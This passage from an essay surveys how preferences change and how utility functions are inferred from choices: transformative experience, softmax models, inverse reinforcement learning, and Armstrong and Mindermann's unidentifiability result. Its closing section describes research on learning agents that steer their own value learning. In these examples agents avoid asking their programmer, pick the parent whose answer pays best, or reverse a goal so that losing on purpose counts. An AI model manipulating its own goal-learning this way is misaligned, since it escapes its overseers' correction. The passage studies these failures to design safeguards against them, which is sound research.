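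Richard Brandt's test of a desire is whether it would survive repeated and vivid attention to all the relevant facts. He applied it to the rich man's aversion to luxury. On this test, whether a desire is rational depends partly on psychology, and a cruel desire might survive. It is also doubtful that anyone could take in all the facts. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel's remark that people can know the facts vividly and still be "dead to the import" that an experience later reveals. To learn the import of life both with and without a child, a prospective parent would have to live both lives, and the first might change how she responded to the second.

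The accounts so far rely on experience, reflection or information. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) propose that preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate the agent, and can change when different properties become salient. Suppose a woman is choosing between a pub, which is sociable, and a concert, which is intricate. She gives sociability a weight of 3 and intricacy a weight of 5, but at first only sociability motivates her, so the pub scores 3 and the concert 0. After she has studied music, intricacy motivates her as well, and the concert scores 5 to the pub's 3, even though she already knew that the music was intricate.

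In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List contrast this with the traditional view that preferences change only through learning. Their model describes the change precisely but doesn't determine whether a property ought to motivate her. An advertisement that made her notice the concert hall's elegant customers could change her preferences by the same mechanism.

The table sets out what takes the place of a prior, of evidence and of conditioning in each account.

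| Account | Starting point | Evidence | Rule for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | The ends she now pursues | What they cost and lead to | Change or drop ends with bad results |
| Millgram | Her earlier judgements of what is good | Which new experiences seem good or bad | Generalise from those cases |
| Richardson | Vague or conflicting ends | Whether her ends support one another | Make them more specific until they do |
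| Brandt | Her present desires | Relevant facts, repeated vividly | Keep the desires that survive |
| Dietrich and List | The properties that now motivate her | None needed | Rank options by whichever properties are salient |

Only Millgram's account suggests an obvious likelihood. The others give her reasons or causes for revising an end, but no numbers for how far to revise it.

### Whether a deeper end stays fixed

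A defender of fixed utilities can object that all these people were serving some deeper end. On this view, the pianist gave up her ambition because she wanted to be happy, and the music student wanted a richer life. The defender argues that any reason to revise an end must come from something the person already cares about, and that this is her real utility function.

This argument moves from the claim that every revision relies on some value to the claim that every revision relies on the same value. Suppose a woman gives up a promotion in her twenties because it would damage her friendships. In her thirties, she drops some of those friends because they leave her no time for music. In her forties, she gives up most of her music because a new career matters more to her. At each stage she uses one value to revise another, and over time she revises all three.

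The defender may answer that she wanted satisfaction throughout. But if satisfaction were her only final end, she should welcome a pill that made her content with anything, and she may well refuse it. The defender could instead say that she always wanted whatever is truly worth wanting. That end might never change, but it doesn't rank music above friendship until she has a view about which is worth more. She would still have to learn her ranking of outcomes, and the fixed end would only be her reason for trying to get it right.

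He could try to include every possible view in one large utility function, as Houlding did with states of mind. To do this in advance, the woman would need to list values she can't yet understand. Villiger notes that some philosophers treat transformative experience as a case of awareness growth, in which an agent starts to consider possibilities she had left out altogether. Once the woman loves music, a theorist can write down a function that includes that love and say she had it from the start, but she couldn't have used that function to decide whether to begin.

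The objection is stronger against someone whose earlier values gave her no reason to change. If nothing the music student cared about gave a reason to learn to love music, it is hard to see how the result differs from the effect of a pill. A parent's attachment falls between these cases. Her earlier wish to love a child gave her a reason to welcome the attachment, but it doesn't explain why she would now refuse to exchange her daughter for another child she would have loved just as much.

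## Inferring a utility function from someone's choices

The parents and music students were trying to work out their own values. Someone who watches what they choose can try to work them out too, like the friend who saw the walker leave her umbrella at home. The observer starts with a prior over the person's possible utility functions and conditions on each choice *c*:

$$P(u\mid c)\propto P(c\mid u)\,P(u)$$

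The likelihood comes from a model of how people choose. The most common one, the softmax rule, assumes that a person usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(a\mid u)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

The number *β* measures how reliably she follows her preferences. If it is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best option.

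Suppose a woman prefers either tea or coffee by one unit of utility, the observer thinks the two equally likely, and *β* is 1. If she prefers tea, she will choose it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If she prefers coffee, she will choose tea with probability 0.27. Seeing her choose tea once therefore raises the observer's probability that she prefers tea from 0.5 to 0.73. Each further choice of tea multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, so three in a row raise the probability to 0.95.

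Unlike the inspector, who had no agreed likelihood for how much an injury mattered, this observer can get one from the softmax rule, but he has to supply the rule himself. He also can't separate *β* from the size of the utilities, because only their product affects the predictions. A utility gap of two units with a *β* of 1/2 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of one unit with a *β* of 1.

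### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer usually supplies a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and the machine searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from someone's behaviour. In the softmax rule, an action's utility is then the total reward the person can expect after taking it.

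*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used the two-option version of the rule to learn how 15 licensed drivers wanted a simulated car to drive. Each driver made 100 choices between pairs of trajectories, and the program updated its probabilities for the weights the driver gave to four features, such as keeping in lane and avoiding collisions. Adding a fifth feature, which a neural network had learned from the choices, improved predictions of 75 further choices for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. Collecting more choices without adding a feature could not have revealed a concern that the original four left out.

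For most problems of this kind, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates it and then selects the situation in which an expert's next demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) allows reward weights to differ between demonstrators. Without that allowance, an observer who saw half of an office's staff drink tea and half drink coffee would conclude that the typical worker has no preference between the two.

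*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people already know their own tastes. The shopper who had never eaten a banana bought one to find out whether she liked it, and an observer who overlooked this would take the purchase as a sign that she did. The paper assumes instead that a person's estimates of her rewards approach the true values, so her total error over *T* choices grows more slowly than *T*. If her total error were the square root of *T*, her average error would be 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

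### How people infer one another's motives

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested whether people make similar inferences about each other. In their games, a chooser picks between two ways of dividing payoffs between himself and another player, and a predictor tries to guess what he will do. The simplest model gives the chooser one weight for his own payoff and one for the other player's. In the first experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer-controlled characters:

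| Character | Weight on own payoff | Weight on the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | 1 | −1 |
| Masochistic | −1 | 0 |

A single choice often fits several utility functions. Suppose a predictor thinks the four are equally likely and uses the softmax rule with a *β* of 1. If the chooser gives up 2 points so that the other player gets 4 more, the probabilities of the utilitarian and the masochist rise to 0.47 each. If he then takes an option that gives him 2 more points and the other player 4 more, the utilitarian's probability rises to 0.81 and the masochist's falls to about 0.10.

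Stanley and colleagues scored each model by how improbable it made the participants' predictions, so lower scores are better. A Bayesian model with a continuous range of weights scored 5,811. The same model without learning scored 10,684, one that used only the most recent choice scored 12,058, and random guessing scored 13,272. They also tried more than 15,000 models in which participants sort people into a few types, and the best scored about 8,470. They acknowledge that other ways of combining memory with new evidence might do as well as Bayes' theorem, and that people might rely on types more when they get less information.

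In the second experiment, 73 students played against one another, and the researchers compared 526 forms of utility function. They found that most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. The choosers disliked being ahead more than being behind, whereas the predictors initially expected the opposite. These results depend on which terms the function includes. If it has no separate term for altruism, for example, a chooser's concern for others will look like a dislike of inequality.

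### What choices leave open

Even with unlimited data and the correct choice rule, an observer can't fully determine a reward function. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function that gives a number to each situation *s*, and let *γ* be the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. Then her behaviour stays the same if we replace her rewards *r* with

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

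where *s*′ is the situation that follows. Suppose *γ* is 1 and we add 5 points whenever a commuter enters a station and subtract 5 whenever she leaves it. Every journey from home to the office has the same total as before, so her choices don't reveal whether she likes stations. The difference would matter if a strike ended some journeys at the station, because only the new function would then give her 5 points for going there.

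*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving that this is essentially the only ambiguity left if the observer knows how actions lead to results and how much the person discounts the future. The observer can remove it by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that standing still is always worth 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this method to more general assumptions. It also explains that if the observer has the wrong model of behaviour, the method still produces a definite reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

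The observer may not know what the person believes either. The tea drinker may have chosen tea because they thought the coffee machine was broken, just as Mr Smith's bets depended on what he thought of his wife's chances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's model of the world and its rewards remains once its behaviour is known.

### The anti-rational tea drinker

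An observer who doesn't know how rational the person is faces a worse problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

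$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

A woman who wants tea and chooses well therefore behaves exactly like one who wants coffee and reliably chooses whatever she wants least. In the softmax rule, this amounts to changing the sign of both *β* and the utilities. If the observer thinks that *β* is equally likely to be 1 or −1, he has four hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.25:

| Hypothesis | Probability of choosing tea | Posterior after three cups of tea |
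|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, *β* = 1 | 0.73 | 0.476 |
| Prefers coffee, *β* = −1 | 0.73 | 0.476 |
| Prefers coffee, *β* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| Prefers tea, *β* = −1 | 0.27 | 0.024 |

The two hypotheses in which she prefers tea have a total probability of 0.5, the same as before she drank anything. If the observer had begun 99 per cent sure that *β* was 1, the three cups would have raised the total to 0.94. But further cups could never raise it above 0.99, because they provide no evidence about the sign of *β*.

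When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the woman wants tea or coffee. Some absurd explanations are also simple. She might want nothing and follow a fixed list of actions, or she might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. A realistic account would be longer, because it has to specify each of her biases and its strength.

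Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd explanations and the minus signs for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They only conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the absurd ones, and support this by arguing that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations, which is worse than leaving the question open.

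Watching her in more situations wouldn't help, since their argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in all of them. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps a creature survive and reproduce, whatever the creature wants. So if he replies that a creature which always chose what it least wanted would have died out, he is assuming that she wants roughly what helps her survive and reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people understand one another's preferences fairly well. They conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone.

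### Assumptions that restore an answer

In the tea example, the observer only needs to assume that *β* is positive, but this assumption can mislead him if the woman's mistakes are systematic. Suppose she would rather drink tea but buys coffee out of habit because she passes a coffee stall on her way to work. After ten coffees, the observer will be more than 99.99 per cent sure that she prefers coffee. He could add the habit to his model and estimate its strength together with her preferences, but he would then need assumptions about which habits and biases people have.

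He could also watch her make choices for which he already knows the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting such data because conclusions about rewards can be badly wrong if the model of behaviour is even somewhat wrong. Suppose the observer starts with the four hypotheses in the table but knows that the woman values a small sum of money one unit above nothing. If she takes the money all three times it is offered, his probability that *β* is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If she then chooses tea three times, his probability that she prefers it rises to 0.91. This estimate depends on knowing that she wants the money and on assuming that she chooses drinks the same way.

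*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn a person's biases from her behaviour on many tasks. It too needs further assumptions, since otherwise she might be minimising the negative of her reward function in every task. Some prior knowledge of the true rewards isn't always enough to remove the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that its analysis stays largely the same when the observer has such knowledge.

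### Whether there is a stable function to infer

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) gave a reason to doubt these methods' assumption that the person has a utility function to find. They showed students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students said whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the highest price they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

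The offers were still orderly, and nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so an observer could fit a sensible utility function to any one student's offers. But with a different number, the same student might have made offers that fit a different function just as well. Ariely and colleagues concluded that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal people's true preferences. They also reported that the effect didn't shrink as people gained experience with a good.

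Later studies have often found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used the same procedure and found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. An irrelevant number probably influences what people will pay, but seldom as much as the offers for the keyboard suggest.

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people have stable preferences which they discover through practice. On his view, people often choose impulsively in an unfamiliar situation, but repetition, feedback and real incentives bring their choices closer to what they want. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the rival idea that preferences are malleable until a person's first decision, which "imprints" them. Both views predict that a person's choices will settle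 down, so steady choices don't show which is right. A more informative test would give two groups different starting numbers and let them practise. The groups' valuations should converge if Plott is right, and stay apart if the first decision imprints them.

In the terms used earlier, Plott's buyer learns a value, whereas the imprinted buyer acquires one. Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility assumes fixed tastes, so it fits only Plott's buyer. In a theory by the psychologist Schrater, an agent also infers her preferences between goods and sums of money, and the amounts on offer affect what she infers. This might explain why a shop's prices influence what customers think a product is worth to them. It wouldn't justify the students' offers, since they could learn nothing about keyboards from their social security numbers.

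A person may not know whether she would pay for an experience or want to be paid for it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

A person can also have stable preferences that don't rank every pair of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that someone who is forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an observer who expects a complete ranking. Suppose a woman can't say whether a career in law or music would be better for her, and picks law one day and music the next. The softmax observer will conclude that the two have nearly equal utility. But if they did, a slightly higher salary in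 law should make her prefer law, and she may still be unable to choose.

### A learner that acts while it learns

Unlike the observer of the tea drinker, who only watched, a learner that also acts on its conclusions may be able to influence them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this problem using an agent that assigns equal probability to only cakes having value and to only deaths having value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which view is right.

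If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or to cause three deaths. Judged by the values it will have after the answer, asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. A badly designed agent would judge both results by its present mixture of values, which halves the expected utility of asking to 1, so it would not ask. This is a version of the argument that Gandhi should refuse the pill, but here it leads the agent to refuse information it needs.

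A better design can still fail. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values change only when it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. Armstrong's remedy is a martingale condition for values. For every action *a* and every possible utility function *u*,

$$E[P(u\mid h)\mid a]=P(u)$$

where *h* is what the agent will have observed. An agent that met this condition and knew the answer would already be certain that only cakes matter, and would gain nothing by not asking.

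*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two actions. A child can ask either parent whether she should become a banker or a doctor, and she will accept that parent's answer. Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career for her, while being a doctor is worth only 1 if medicine is. The table shows the probability that she will end up aiming to be a banker.

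| What she believes about her parents | If she asks her mother | If she asks her father |
|---|---|---|
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | 1 | 0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, she violates the condition and in effect chooses her own goal. She asks her mother and gets 10, because asking her father would get her only 1. If asking her mother took 1 point off her score whichever career was right, she would still ask her and get 9, even though she could already predict the answer.

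She meets the condition in the other two rows, but the third still has a problem. If her parents disagree, her goal depends on whom she asked. Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess how an agent can exploit this. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want its side to lose. The goal has a 1/2 chance of being a White win whether or not the agent reverses it, so the condition holds. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

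In his 2015 paper, Armstrong had already strengthened the condition to hold given any fact, and this version rules out the trick. Given that the coin lands heads, the probability that the agent will want White to win is 1 if it leaves the goal alone and 0 if it reverses it. The 2020 paper instead requires that the probability of each reward function depend only on the facts *μ* about the world, which the agent's actions may reveal but can't change:

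$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The second row of the child's table meets this requirement, since each parent's answer is evidence of the same fact.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child's problem on a small grid, where each step subtracted 0.1 points and the father was nearer than the mother. They counted the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner asked neither and went straight for the banker's reward. It calculated an expected score of 4.9 points but scored −0.1 under the correct reward function. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father and calculated an expected score of 5.2 points, but averaged 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer. A learner whose goal was whatever the mother would have said averaged 5.0.

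That last learner couldn't influence its goal, because what the mother would have said doesn't depend on what the learner does. A designer can use the same method for any learning process by picking a course of action in advance and defining the right goal as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. But someone has to decide that the mother's answer defines the goal, and the agent can't learn this by asking her. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, the agent will almost certainly be able to push its expected conclusion in one direction.

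Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes an agent whose utility function changes without any claim that it has learned something. When the function changes from *u* to *v*, the agent gets a constant amount of extra utility to make up the difference. If it could expect 10 units from keeping *u* and 3 from adopting *v*, it gets 7 extra units for changing, so it has no reason to prevent the change or to bring it about. The drawback is that, before the change, the agent would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain in *u*.
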